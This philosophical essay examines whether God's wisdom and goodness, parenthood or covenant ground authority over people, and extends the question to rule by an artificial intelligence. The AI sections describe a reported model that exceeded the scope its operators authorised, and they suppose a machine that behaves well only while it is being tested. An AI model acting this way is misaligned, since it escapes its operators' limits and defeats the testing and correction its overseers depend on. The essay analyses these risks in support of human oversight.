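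Other philosophers think God has more authority than Murphy allows. According to Moral Apologetics' summary, *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 2*, John Hare holds that people are accountable to God whether or not they acknowledge it. Hare thinks that God reports existing reasons and also creates new ones by his choices, for instance by placing one person next to another who needs help. That would meet Hadsell's test, but only if God's choices can bind people who have not accepted them, which is the point in dispute. *Divine authority and the virtue of religion* (2019) instead tries to derive God's authority from justice, an approach in the spirit of Aquinas that Murphy mentions but does not examine. Hadsell appeals to God's parenthood. All of these replies add something to wisdom and goodness, which suggests that their defenders do not think those qualities are enough. Swan sides with Murphy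 against Hadsell and holds that adults come under God's authority only by entering a covenant with him.

### Experts and bosses

The American philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point about politics in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He answers an expert who claims power with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some people know better than others how a country should be run, but denies that their knowledge entitles them to run it.

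Part of Estlund's case is that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept, and that reasonable citizens will disagree about who the experts are. This objection would lose its force if everybody agreed that a ruler was supremely wise, whereas Murphy's applies even to a God whose wisdom nobody doubts.

Estlund also has an argument that poses a problem for Murphy. In his example, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger after a plane crash to do as she says so that they can help the injured. The passenger refuses. Estlund thinks the refusal is void because it was wrong, so the passenger is bound as if he had agreed. If refusing to submit to God is also morally wrong, as Murphy sometimes says, then by the same reasoning that refusal is void and God has authority over everyone after all.

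Murphy could avoid this by saying that the refuser is only irrational, or by rejecting Estlund's principle. The second reply has some appeal. A rich man may be wrong to refuse a fair request to guarantee his brother's loan, but the bank can't pursue him as though he had signed. In any case, the authority of Estlund's flight attendant depends on the injured passengers and the lack of time. If she and the passenger were alone in a departure lounge, her greater knowledge of aircraft would give her no right to his help, so the example does little to support basing authority on wisdom alone.

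### Raz and the harbour master

The strongest defence of step 4 is Joseph Raz's theory of legitimate authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception because it treats authorities as serving the people they direct. In the normal case, a person has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by taking his directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. An expert can therefore gain legitimate authority over you if his directives are useful enough.

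Suppose that Ines, the skipper of a fishing boat, has to decide each morning whether the sea is calm enough to cross the sandbar at the harbour mouth. She wants a catch, but she also has to bring her four crew home. Out of 100 doubtful mornings, she would judge 80 correctly. The harbour master, who has wave buoys and forty years of records, would judge 95 correctly. They would agree on 81 mornings and be right on 78 of those. On the other 19, he would be right 17 times and she would be right twice.

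If Ines treats his decision only as advice, and follows it unless she thinks he is wrong, she will do what she would have done without him and get 80 mornings right. If she obeys him even when she disagrees, she will get 95 right. She could get 97 right by overruling him only on the two mornings when she knows better, but we are assuming she can't tell those from the 17 when she disagrees and he is right. So the best way to act on her own reasons, which are the catch and the crew, is to stop weighing them herself once he has decided. This explains well how setting aside one's judgment can be sensible instead of servile, and God, who is right on all hundred mornings, seems easily to qualify for this kind of obedience.

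But a forecaster on the radio might have the same record as the harbour master. Ines would then do just as well by treating his bulletin as binding, yet he surely has no right to her obedience, and she owes him no apology if she sails anyway. Stephen Darwall, another American philosopher, has made this sort of objection to Raz. Someone may have every reason to treat your words as orders even though you have no standing to demand anything of her or hold her to account.

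Raz's theory does better when an order settles something that was open. The channel takes one boat at a time, and it doesn't matter which goes first as long as everyone knows the order. When the harbour master says that Ines goes third, that becomes her place because he said so, and this is the feature Hadsell looks for in practical authority. God's commands sometimes work like this. Any day would do for a common day of rest, so a community that wants one benefits when somebody chooses. But the harbour master can settle the order only because the other skippers listen to him too, so this part of his authority comes from his position in the harbour, not his wisdom.

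Raz's theory also allows a government's authority to vary by person and subject. He points out that a pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's rules on drug safety, although her neighbours are. No one's expertise would exempt them from the authority of a God who knows everything, and the same might be true of an artificial ruler. If the ruler's advantage in knowledge over the pharmacologist were as great as its advantage over her neighbours, Raz's test would give it much wider authority than any human government has.

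### Where deciding for oneself counts for more

Raz adds that an authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Crossing a sandbar is such a matter, because avoiding drowning is more important than choosing one's own route.

Suppose the harbour master can also predict with 95 per cent accuracy which marriages will last, and he tells Ines not to marry the man she loves. She might be wise to hear him out. But he would have no authority to forbid the wedding, however accurate he is, because a good part of a marriage's value is that two people have chosen each other. The same is true, to varying degrees, of friendships, careers and religious vows. Swan quotes Murphy's remark that human beings are "in large measure self-directing", and Raz's reservation protects this capacity even against someone who would direct them better.

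This makes the reservation awkward for anyone who defends God's authority over the whole of life. A believer may answer that some mistakes are worse than a bad marriage. If a choice could lose someone eternal happiness, it seems strange to say that she should make it without help. Yet Christians have often held that God wants people to turn to him freely, and so cares how they come to him as well as whether they do. If that is right, even God has a reason to leave some choices to people.

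An artificial ruler offers no eternal happiness, so it would need another reason to take over such choices. The harder cases are collective decisions, such as whether a country should flood a valley for a reservoir or how much it should spend on keeping a dying language alive. A machine might forecast the results of each option very well, but citizens could reasonably think that making the decision themselves is part of the point.

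### Competence and trustworthiness in machines

Classical theism defines God as perfectly wise and perfectly good, so anyone who accepts that this God exists must accept that he has both qualities. A machine can have one without the other, because skill at predicting what people will do is as useful for swindling them as for helping them. A defender of rule by an artificial intelligence therefore needs evidence that it is both wise and good.

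Evidence of wisdom in AI systems is growing. In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal forecasting cups on Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurately estimating the probability of future events. Forecasting is a large part of government. A minister who wants to cut unemployment, for example, has to predict whether a policy will work and what it will cost. Forecasting is also an unusually objective test of ability, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Still, a system can win a forecasting cup by accurately estimating whether governments will fall without knowing whether they ought to.

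The evidence on trustworthiness is less encouraging. In September 2026 Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised. This does not prove malice, and the tests deserve credit for catching the problem. But Plato wanted to choose magistrates for their obedience to the laws, and a candidate that exceeds its instructions falls short on the quality he thought mattered most. Raz's account also counts against such a candidate, because it limits the harbour master's authority to the harbour.

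These findings concern different systems, and neither establishes how a later one would behave. They do show that engineers can build a highly competent system without ensuring that it behaves well, a possibility that the definition of God rules out. Even a machine with perfect competence and perfect conduct would support the argument only as far as step 3. Its subjects would have excellent reason to follow its recommendations, but they would still need an answer to Estlund's question.

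### How could its subjects tell?

Aristotle required that the rulers' superiority be obvious to the ruled. People can easily see that gods are taller and stronger than they are, but goodness is harder to recognise, particularly for those who have less of it. Aristotle's defence of ordinary citizens as judges of their rulers gives some reason for hope. He says that the person who lives in a house may judge it better than the builder, and that a guest judges a feast better than the cook. Similarly, people who could not have designed a machine's health policy can notice whether their children are well.

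Subjects can judge a ruler by its effects on them when harms show up quickly. A guest can tell whether the soup is salty, but not whether it contains a poison that takes twenty years to act. A ruler that controlled schools and news would also have some influence over what its subjects liked. Aristotle considers the rival view that only doctors can judge a doctor, which here would mean having other machines inspect the ruler. That would help if they were independent of it, but machines trained on similar data may share its faults, and people would then have to decide which inspectors to trust.

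Milton's Abdiel claims to know God's goodness from experience, which is how people usually come to trust one another. But experience can mislead when the superior party controls what happens. God limits the strength of both armies in the first day's battle, so the rebels learn from the fighting only what he allows. Satan sees that his side has held out and concludes that God is less powerful and less far-seeing than everyone had believed. A machine that could recognise a test might similarly mislead its testers by behaving well for as long as the test lasted.

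Engineers have advantages that Milton's angels lacked. They can copy a machine, put it through the same situation ten thousand times, and examine its inner workings, if they know what to look for. But nobody can test in advance how unchecked power affects its holder, which was Kronos's worry. Good conduct under human control is weak evidence of how a machine would behave without that control, just as an owner's care for slaves whose labour he needs is weak evidence of kindness.

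Raz's account suggests a more cautious approach. People could give a machine authority over one task at a time, beginning with tasks where mistakes show up soon and can be corrected, and keep the power to revoke that authority. Ines can check the harbour master's record at the end of each winter. She has no such record for a decision whose results will appear in sixty years, so she could ask the machine for advice, compare it with other advice, and leave the decision to humans.

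## Parenthood and covenant as sources of divine authority

A mother can oblige her six-year-old to go to bed simply by telling her to. Nicholas Hadsell, a philosopher at Baylor University, thinks God has the same kind of authority over every human being. Kyle Swan, of California State University, Sacramento, replied in August 2026 that this is the wrong model for adults, and that God gains authority over them only when they enter a covenant with him.

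### Authority for the sake of a task

In *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, Hadsell argues roughly as follows:

1. Whoever causes a person to exist is her parent, and owes her a parent's care.
2. God causes every human being to exist.
3. A parent's care includes a close relationship with the child, unless there is a good reason against it.
4. God is holy and human beings are not, so he cannot have that relationship with them until he has made them fit for it.
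5. He can make them fit only by training their wills, which requires the authority to command them and hold them to account.
6. Whoever has a duty must have the authority needed to carry it out.
7. So God has authority over human beings, whether or not they consent.

The first step comes from Immanuel Kant, who reasoned that parents bring a child into the world without her consent and so owe it to her to make her content with her condition. Hadsell compares parents to a driver who has injured someone. If the driver sends a proxy to the hospital instead of going himself, the victim may reasonably feel slighted. A father who abandons his daughter similarly slights her, even if somebody else brings her up well. Hadsell also holds, with Augustine, that people have a need for God that nothing else can satisfy, so nobody else could take God's place.

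Believers have objected to several of these steps. Some deny that God can have duties, and Hadsell suggests they instead think of God as owing it to himself to act lovingly towards what he has made. Calvinists may reject the second step's use of parenthood, since for Calvin God is the father only of those he adopts. An objection to the fifth step is that an omnipotent God could presumably make people holy overnight. Hadsell replies that this would violate their dignity or form their characters badly, but he notes that the philosopher Marilyn Adams thought it no worse than a mother changing a toddler's nappy against his will. If she was right, God could do his duty without giving any orders.

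The argument has an advantage over the appeals to will and power because it limits what God may command. He has authority only for the sake of making people holy, so an order to do something vile would have no authority.

The sixth step is the weakest. Suppose a man promises to lend his sister a car that belongs to their neighbour. He cannot keep the promise without a right to the car, but promising does not give him one. If nobody can have a duty he is unable to carry out, the man never had a duty to deliver the car, and a critic can say the same about God's supposed duty to train people by command. Hadsell therefore needs a further reason why authority should follow from this duty. There is such a reason with small children, because a toddler can't judge traffic and somebody has to decide for her when to cross.

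### Growing up

Swan accepts that God is our parent, that we need a relationship with him, and that we need his direction to become fit for it, but denies that this gives God authority over adults. God made creatures who can weigh reasons and decide for themselves, and it would be surprising if he then treated them like children.

Parents can still advise and plead with their adult children, but they can no longer command them. If a forty-year-old daughter still asks her father's permission before spending money, he has a sort of authority over her, but only as long as she chooses to accept it. Swan therefore thinks the comparison with parents favours Murphy, who held that God has authority only over those who have submitted to him.

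Hadsell had anticipated part of this objection, which goes back to Locke. He replied that parents expose a child to risks that last all her life, so their task lasts too, and that God's task of making people holy takes at least a lifetime. Swan answers that this confuses a lasting responsibility with a lasting right to give orders. He is right that someone can have the responsibility without the right. A sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous may spend twenty years helping a woman stay sober, and tell her bluntly what to do, but she can change sponsors whenever she likes.

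Hadsell could say that in matters of holiness even the wisest adult is as helpless as a toddler in traffic. Swan concedes that human abilities are incomparably lower than God's, but he treats maturity as a threshold that normal adults have passed. Swan's view seems better, because an adult does not become a child when someone much cleverer is present. Still, people can be mature about money and helpless about something else, so Hadsell might reasonably ask which abilities count towards maturity.

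The disagreement is sharpest over a rebel who says she does not want to be made holy, have a relationship with God or obey him. Hadsell replies that God made everyone for union with himself, so she longs for it "in her heart of hearts", though confusion and other desires hide this from her. Hadsell compares her to an especially disobedient child whose parents keep their authority even if they never improve her.

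Swan says he might accept this account of her heart and still deny that it gives God authority. She may be foolish or deceive herself about what she wants, but so do many adults. Unless something has damaged her ability to reason, her mistake gives her a strong reason to change course but gives no one the standing to make her. Suppose a man insists he never wants to see his brother again, but his wife knows he misses him. She can tell him so, and even buy him a train ticket, but he doesn't wrong her by staying home.

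### The agreement at Sinai

Swan finds his alternative in the Hebrew Bible. In Exodus 19, God reminds the Israelites that he brought them out of Egypt and offers to make them his treasure among the peoples if they keep his covenant. They answer together that they will do everything he has said. In Exodus 24, they agree again after hearing the laws, and a third time after Moses writes the laws down and reads them aloud. On Swan's reading, they could have refused. The dietary laws did not apply even to foreigners living among them.

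A covenant also calls for more general commands than parenthood does. A parent may make one daughter do her homework at the kitchen table and let her more reliable sister work where she likes, but Swan thinks adults should live under general rules that they have had a chance to consider.

One difficulty for Swan is that in Genesis God tells Noah, without asking anyone's agreement, that he will demand an account for every human life taken. Swan replies that people already have reason to treat killing as forbidden. But by his own distinction, having a good reason not to kill is different from having a duty to God not to kill. On Swan's view, it seems that God may rightly object to a murder outside the covenant but has no special authority to forbid it.

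Early rabbis also thought that God had to ask for the people's consent to rule them. *In the Shadow of the Mountain* (Blidstein, 1992) collects examples from the Mekhilta, an ancient rabbinic commentary on Exodus. In one, a king enters a province and asks, "May I be your king?" The people ask what good he has done them, so he builds their city wall, brings in water and fights their battles, and when he asks again they say yes. In another, a king's attendants urge him to issue decrees, but he refuses until the people have accepted his reign. The Israelites even bargain with God, agreeing to answer for one another's public sins but not for secret ones, and God gives way.

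The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), compared the covenant to a democracy. After leaving Egypt, he wrote, the Hebrews owed obedience to nobody, and they transferred their natural rights to God alone. Since they named no spokesman, everyone had an equal right to consult God and interpret his laws. But God's voice from the fire so terrified them that they asked Moses to listen on their behalf and promised to obey whatever he reported. Spinoza thought this cancelled the first covenant and gave Moses the power of a king, leaving the people no right to choose his successor.

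He also argued that people have no natural duty to obey God, because if they did, God would not have needed to make a covenant. Hadsell could answer that an agreement may add to an authority that already exists. For example, a mother who negotiates pocket money with her son hasn't conceded that her authority as his mother depends on his consent.

Spinoza insists that the Hebrews made their covenant freely, but he also holds that anyone who transfers his power to a ruler, willingly or under compulsion, has to obey for as long as the ruler can enforce commands. Freedom therefore matters little in his theory, which is close to Hobbes's appeal to power. Spinoza also makes a useful distinction between slaves, sons and subjects. A slave obeys orders given for his master's benefit, a son obeys orders given for his own, and a subject obeys orders given for the common good, in which he shares. By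 this standard, neither Hadsell nor Swan makes God's people slaves, but an adult who has to obey orders given for his own good may still feel that he is being treated as a child.

### The mountain overhead

Exodus says that the people stood at the foot of Mount Sinai, but the Hebrew can also mean that they stood underneath it. In the Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and argument, Rabbi Avdimi takes "underneath" literally. In the translation published by the Steinsaltz Center (2012), God holds the mountain over the people like a tub and tells them that if they accept the Torah, his law, that is excellent, "and if not, there will be your burial".

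Rav Aha objects that this provides a great "protest" against the Torah. Novick (2015) explains in *Standing Under Sinai* that the word is a legal term for a document in which witnesses certify that someone took part in a transaction against his will. Such a protest would give Israel a way out of the contract. A later rabbi, Rava, cites a verse from the book of Esther to answer that the Jews accepted the law again, this time willingly, in the time of the Persian king Ahasuerus.

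As Blidstein points out, Rava agrees with Rav Aha that a coerced acceptance could not be enough. Blidstein also thinks the threat was a late addition to an older story, in which the people huddle under the mountain for shelter from the thunder. Most of the early traditions he examines stress consent.

The appeal to Esther also has problems. The verse is about keeping the festival of Purim, and Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Freedom, Coercion, and the Nature of the Covenant* asks why God punished Jews for their sins long before Purim if the agreement was not yet binding. But Rava chose a suitable occasion for a free acceptance, because the Hebrew text of Esther never mentions God, and no fire or voice frightened anybody into agreeing.

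The Tosafists, medieval commentators, asked why God would threaten people who had already promised to obey. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *He Overturned the Mountain upon Them*, they answered that the Israelites might have gone back on their word when they saw the great fire. The threat would then enforce a promise instead of extracting one, which is easier to justify. But the fire also told the Israelites something new about God, and people who learn something like that about the other party before a contract is complete usually want to reconsider.

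Meir Simcha of Dvinsk, a rabbi who died in 1926, thought the mountain might be a figure of speech but the coercion was real, because nobody who experienced God so directly could have refused him. This is a harder problem than the threat, because a ruler can promise not to threaten people but can't easily stop being overwhelming.

Sefaria's *Power and Consent* quotes the political philosopher Michael Sandel on a tradition that the universe depended on Israel's acceptance. If so, he says, the people had the strongest possible reason to consent, which made their consent "more or less beside the point".

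The captain of a sinking ship has little choice about accepting a tow, but he still owes the tug's owner a fair fee. He would owe nothing if the owner had caused the sinking, and a court might reduce a fee that exploited his danger. Consent given in desperate need can therefore still count, depending on who caused the need and whether the terms exploit it. The king in the parable passes this test, since he builds the wall first and the people can apparently keep it if they reject him. God's position is more complicated, because he created both the people and the conditions that put them in need.

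The captain's case also shows why consent matters even when there is an overwhelming reason to give it. He has such a reason to accept the tow, but if he foolishly declines, he has not hired the tug. Similarly, the stakes at Sinai might show that refusal would have been mad, or even that God should have prevented it, but they do not show that the people had agreed.

### Children of the covenant

Even a perfectly free agreement at Sinai would have bound only those who were there. Swan replies that the covenant did not pass to their descendants by birth alone. The people renewed it before they entered the promised land, again at Shechem under Joshua, when Saul became king, and after the exile. Every seventh year they gathered with their children and the foreigners living among them to hear the whole covenant.

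The Bible supports him only in part. At Shechem, Joshua tells the people to choose whom they will serve and warns them that they will find God hard to serve, as an honest party to a contract should. But in Deuteronomy, Moses says that the covenant includes people who are not present. In 2 Chronicles, King Asa's subjects renew it with an oath that anyone who will not seek God shall die, so their consent is coerced too.

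Swan counts the duty to teach children the covenant as part of what sustains it, and people who have heard it praised since infancy will probably accept it. Their acceptance can still be genuine, since most people grow into their language, friendships and politics in much the same way. But it means little if they cannot leave. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made this point about governments in 1748. He compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who hardly consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

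### What a covenant with a machine would require

Hadsell's argument does not transfer to an artificial ruler, because such a ruler would not have caused the human race to exist. Giving the machine a parental task, such as keeping everyone healthy, would not give it a parent's authority either. Similarly, a hotel that tells its night porter to keep the street quiet does not give him the right to send the neighbours to bed. A machine that could predict people's deepest wishes might say of its opponents what Hadsell says of the rebel, but Swan's reply would apply to it too.

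A people could in principle agree to be ruled by a machine, however. If agreement gives God authority over adults, it can give other rulers authority too. The rabbis compared God to a human king. In an essay on the Rabbi Sacks Legacy website, the former British chief rabbi Jonathan Sacks drew from Exodus the principle that no government is legitimate without the consent of the governed, even if the governor is the creator of heaven and earth. The covenant is therefore no more a precedent for an artificial ruler than for an elected human one.

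Such an agreement would count only if people could refuse it and still live tolerably. In the Mekhilta, God offers the Torah to other nations, and each asks what is in it. The descendants of Esau decline when they hear that it forbids murder. A vote on an artificial ruler would offer a comparable choice only if it took place before the machine ran the power stations and the banks. After that, voters would have to consider what might happen if they refused, even if the machine never mentioned it. A majority vote would also leave a minority who had not agreed, whereas the Israelites are supposed to have answered with one voice.

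The people would need to know the terms as well. The book of the covenant was short enough for Moses to read aloud in one sitting. Engineers could publish an artificial ruler's rules too, but they could not tell from them how a system trained on examples would apply a phrase like "public welfare" to an unforeseen case. Human constitutions are also vague, and judges disagree about what they mean. But if the machine settled such disagreements, it would be interpreting the limits on its own power. In Spinoza's account, the Hebrews lost their equal share in government when they let Moses alone interpret God's commands.

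A country could renew its covenant with the machine by voting every ten years, but each vote would be less free than the last if people forgot how to do the work the machine had taken over. After forty years there might be nobody left who had ever drawn up a budget or run a hospital, so citizens who were unhappy with the machine might keep it because they could not manage without it. To keep refusal possible, they would have to go on training officials to do this work, even though they hoped not to need them.

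A covenant also needs a ruler that keeps its word, and believers can rely on God's nature for this. A machine's engineers, however, might retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and people would have to know whether the new version was still bound by the old one's promises, as a company remains liable for its debts when its directors change. Spinoza asks who in his senses would trust the promises of someone with the will and the power to do as he likes. He was writing about treaties between states, but the question applies equally when one party can outthink and outlast the other.

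Finally, the people need a remedy if the ruler breaks the agreement. In the Bible they can do little but complain, as in Psalm 44, where they protest that they have kept the covenant and tell God to wake up. A machine's subjects could in principle have a better remedy, such as a human court with the power to dismiss it, but the more capable the machine was, the harder it would be to guarantee that the court could enforce its judgment. If the court could, the people would have kept final authority, as Spinoza thought the Hebrews had in practice, and the machine would be closer to an official than to a king.

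## Equality under God, and attempts to pass his right to other rulers

The Israelites left Sinai with God as their king, and for several generations they had no other. In the book of Judges, after Gideon defeats the Midianites, the men of Israel ask him to rule them, and his son and grandson after him. Gideon refuses for himself and his son, and tells them that the Lord will rule over them. His answer suggests an argument for God's rule, which is that no human being can be king as long as God is. This argument doesn't depend on God's power, his wisdom or anything he has done for his subjects.

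The Israelites later change their minds. In 1 Samuel 8 they ask for a king so they can be like other nations, and God tells the prophet Samuel that they have rejected God, not Samuel. Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his chariots and their daughters for his kitchens, give their best vineyards to his officials, and eventually make them his slaves. They still insist on a king, and God gives them one.

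A decent king could avoid most of what Samuel predicts by hiring his charioteers and leaving the vineyards alone. God's own complaint would remain, because the king would still have taken God's place. *The Hebrew Republic*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the Harvard scholar Eric Nelson, points out that many classical Jewish sources treat rule by God and rule by man as mutually exclusive. The review finds the same idea in Leviticus, which forbids the enslavement of Hebrews because they are already God's servants. But the same chapter lets Israelites buy slaves from the surrounding nations and leave them to their children. God's claim protected only the Hebrews, so ruling out all human mastery requires the further belief that everyone is God's servant.

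### How a common master could make his subjects equal

In its general form, the argument is short:

1. God alone is by right the lord of human beings.
2. Nobody else can have that right unless God gives it to him.
3. God has not made any human being the lord of another.
4. So no human being is by right the lord of another.

Preachers often illustrate equality under God by saying that an emperor and a beggar are equally low beside him. This doesn't prove much, because a difference that is negligible in comparison with God can still matter between two people, and the emperor may still mistreat the beggar.

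Having a master in common does not make people equal either. A Roman landowner might own everyone on his estate and still put one slave in charge of the others as overseer. The overseer had no right of his own to command, but his orders carried the owner's authority, so the field hands had to obey them. God's subjects are therefore equal only if he has appointed no overseers, which is step 3 of the argument. Paul writes in his letter to the Romans that God has ordained the existing powers, which is awkward for that step.

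Any absolute ruler makes his subjects equal to one another to some degree. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that subjects are equal in the presence of their sovereign, as servants are in the presence of their master. But a human sovereign still leaves at least one human being above the others, whereas no human being holds that position if the sovereign is God. The argument therefore needs a ruler of a different kind from his subjects, which is also why it has attracted people who otherwise disliked kings.

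The conclusion rules out lords, but not every kind of government. Members of a rowing club can elect a treasurer and pay their fees when she asks without making her their superior in any deeper sense, because her job is limited and they can replace her. Deuteronomy even describes a king of roughly this sort. He must not pile up horses, wives or silver, and he must copy out the law and read it every day so that he does not think himself above his brothers.

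### Milton and the king as idol

European republicans had long argued that republics were better than monarchies. Nelson writes in *The Hebrew Republic* that some went further in the seventeenth century and claimed that republics were the only legitimate governments. In an earlier article, *‘Talmudical Commonwealthsmen’ and the Rise of Republican Exclusivism* (2007), he attributes the change to Christian scholars who had begun to read rabbinic commentary on Samuel and Deuteronomy.

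The rabbis disagreed about whether Israel should have a king. One tradition in the Talmud held that God had commanded Israel to appoint one after entering the promised land. Some commentators who accepted this explained God's anger at the request for a king by saying that the elders had properly asked for a king to judge them, whereas the common people had only wanted to resemble their neighbours. But *Devarim Rabbah*, a collection of commentary on Deuteronomy, treated monarchy as equivalent to idolatry because it meant bowing to flesh and blood instead of God, according to a review of Nelson's book for the Hoover Institution. In another rabbinic passage, God tells Israel that he had meant them to live like wild asses, which grow up in the desert and fear no man. Wilhelm Schickard, a German Hebrew scholar, translated this passage into Latin in 1625.

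Another review of the book, The New Republic's *Modern Times*, notes that the Talmud's view prevailed in Jewish law, but Christians could choose whichever opinion suited them. John Milton chose the one hostile to kings in his *Defence of the English People* (1651), which answered Salmasius, a French scholar who had defended the executed Charles I. Salmasius had admitted that some rabbis thought their ancestors should have had no king but God, and Milton replied that he agreed with those rabbis.

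In a passage that Nelson quotes, Milton reasons that a king expects people to revere him and pay him almost divine honours, so asking for a king looks like a kind of idolatry. He adds that whoever sets over himself an earthly master who is above all laws comes close to setting up a strange god, who is seldom reasonable and more often brutish. He concludes that lordship over men belongs to God alone.

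Milton's reasons support a weaker conclusion than he wants. A king who obeys the courts and cycles to work without a guard is not above the laws and demands no worship. Only the claim that lordship belongs to God would count against such a king, and if "lordship" means any kind of rule, it would count equally against the Council of State, which employed Milton. The more defensible claim is that no one may rule without being answerable to the ruled. Algernon Sidney, another republican of the period, once took this view, saying he would be content with the kind of king Deuteronomy describes, provided that the people could punish him if he turned out otherwise. Nelson acknowledges that Milton, too, sometimes allowed in later writings that a monarchy could be acceptable.

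In *Paradise Lost*, Milton gives the argument to Adam, who has just learned from the archangel Michael that one of his descendants will make himself lord over his brothers. Adam protests that God gave humans absolute dominion over beasts, fish and birds, but kept the title of lord over men for himself and "human left from human free". Michael agrees that the man is wicked, but says that people lost true liberty at the fall, and that God justly subjects them to violent masters because they let their passions govern their reason. Augustine similarly held that slavery is a punishment for sin. Michael adds that this punishment does not excuse the tyrant, so a conquered people may deserve their conqueror even though he has no right to rule them.

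A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that rabbinic texts were the real source of these ideas. Most of the works Christians could read were ones a twelve-year-old Jewish boy would know, and the reviewer suspects that an imagined ancient Israel inspired the ideas more than the rabbis did. This question matters mainly for the history, because the argument soon developed independently of its source. Middlebury's *The Biblical Argument Against Kings*, a report of a talk by Nelson, notes that Thomas Paine used the argument a century later in *Common Sense*, his pamphlet for American independence.

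### Filmer's Adam and Locke's questions

A royalist could accept that lordship belongs to God alone and still deny that this made kings illegitimate, if God had passed some of his right on to them. Filmer, Locke's opponent in the *First Treatise*, offered the best-known account of how God had done so:

1. God made Adam ruler of the whole world.
2. Adam's authority included authority over his descendants, who were born subject to him.
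3. This authority passed down to Adam's heirs.
4. Living kings hold the place of those heirs.
5. So subjects owe their kings the obedience that Adam's children owed him.

Filmer starts from the fact that people are born into a household, under an authority they did not choose, and not as free adults considering whether to accept a government. He thought political authority was of the same kind.

Filmer said that Adam was a king from the moment of his creation, before he had any subjects, in "habit" though not in "act". Locke answers that in this sense Filmer was an author before he wrote his book. He also points out that in Genesis God grants dominion to "them", after Eve has been made, so the grant cannot have made Adam sole monarch.

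Locke insists that a grant conveys only what its words express, and Genesis lists fish, birds and land animals with no sign that people are included. He rejects the reply Filmer might make, that "every living thing that moveth" also covers Adam's children, because God later uses the same Hebrew words when he gives Noah every moving thing to eat. If the phrase included people in the first grant, it would include them in the second, and princes might eat their subjects. Locke concludes that God set the human species above the animals without setting any person above the others.

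Even a clear grant to Adam would not help a living king unless somebody could identify Adam's heir. In the *First Treatise*, Locke asks whether the infant son of a dead eldest brother comes before a capable younger brother, and whether a daughter comes before her uncle. Countries settle such questions by their own laws, but Filmer needs a rule set by God or nature, and there is none. If there is one true heir, every other king is a usurper, and the heir may be an obscure commoner. Filmer replied that people should treat whoever holds power as if he were the heir. Locke objected that this would have made Oliver Cromwell a lawful king, which no royalist could accept.

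Locke's reply leaves room for his own exception, a clear declaration by God, but it shows how much evidence such a claim requires. God must have made a grant, its words must cover the people the ruler wants to rule, and the ruler must be recognisably the one it names, but Filmer's kings met none of these conditions.

### Peterson and Schmitt on one God and one ruler

Some defenders of monarchy relied on resemblance instead of descent, reasoning that if there is one God in heaven, there ought to be one ruler on earth. Eusebius, a fourth-century bishop, praised the emperor Constantine in this way. He also thought that the Roman Empire had prepared people to believe in one God by ending the rivalry among many small states.

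Erik Peterson, a German theologian, attacked this comparison in *Monotheism as a Political Problem* (1935), two years after Hitler came to power. He argued that the doctrine of the Trinity, that God is three persons sharing one nature, had made the comparison untenable. Gregory of Nazianzus, a theologian of the generation after Constantine, still called God's rule a monarchy, but one that belongs to Father, Son and Spirit together. Nothing in creation has that kind of unity, so no emperor can claim to be its image. Peterson added, following Augustine, that no emperor could bring the peace that Christians hope for. He concluded that Christians could no longer use their doctrine of God to justify a political order.

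Peterson's conclusion is sounder than his argument for it. Even if a ruler resembled God, the resemblance wouldn't give that ruler God's authority, just as looking like a judge doesn't entitle a man to sentence anybody. Gideon turned down a crown because he believed in one God, and he had no doctrine of the Trinity. Jews and Muslims can therefore reject the comparison as firmly as Peterson did.

Peterson was arguing partly against Carl Schmitt, a jurist who had joined the Nazi party in 1933. In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt claimed that the main concepts of the modern theory of the state are theological concepts in secular form. For example, he compared a sovereign's power to suspend the law in an emergency with God's power to work miracles. Schmitt did not publish his full answer to Peterson until 1970, ten years after Peterson's death. He complained that Peterson had refuted one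 court bishop's case for one kind of monarchy and then announced the end of all political theology. He also argued that somebody has to decide which questions are religious and which are political, and that this decision is itself political.

Schmitt's complaint that Peterson generalises too far is fair. A preacher who says that God demands fair wages is also drawing politics from theology, and Peterson's argument about emperors does not apply to him. Schmitt's second argument establishes less. Deciding where religion ends does not give someone God's authority, just as deciding whether the ball crossed the line does not make a football referee a player. Still, the question of who decides is hard for anyone who wants God to rule directly.

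### Who speaks for God?

The elders who asked Samuel for a king objected to his sons, whom he had appointed as judges and who took bribes. Even under God's kingship, the Israelites had been subject to human authority, because his rule reached them through judges and priests, some of whom were corrupt. Spinoza's account of Moses raises the same difficulty. If a ruler does not speak to all his subjects himself, someone has to tell them what he wants, and that person may gain the power that the arrangement was supposed to deny to everyone.

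Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian writer whom Nasser's government hanged in 1966, thought Islam avoided this. In *Milestones* (1964), he argued that sovereignty belongs to God alone, and that wherever some people make laws for others, the lawmakers are lords and the rest are their servants. He applied this to parliaments and communist parties as much as to kings. He believed that submission to God's law would free everyone from servitude to other people. Qutb anticipated the objection about spokesmen. He denied that he wanted government by priests or by men who claimed to speak for God, and held that God would rule when God's laws were in force.

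Khaled Abou El Fadl, a professor of Islamic law in Los Angeles, replies that laws do not implement themselves. His 2003 essay *Islam and the Challenge of Democracy* retells a story about Ali, the fourth caliph. Rebels had accused Ali of letting men judge a dispute that was God's to judge. He laid his hand on a copy of the Qur'an and told it to speak to the people. When they protested that it was only paper and ink, he answered that this was why it needed human interpreters.

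Suppose that God's law forbids lending at interest. A court still has to decide whether a late-payment fee counts as interest. A shopkeeper can say the judge is mistaken if he presents his ruling as his own best reading, but if he presents it as God's will, her disagreement becomes defiance of God. Without denying that God is sovereign, Abou El Fadl concludes that once a state has adopted and enforced an interpretation, the result is the state's law and no longer God's, so officials must answer for it as for anything else they do.

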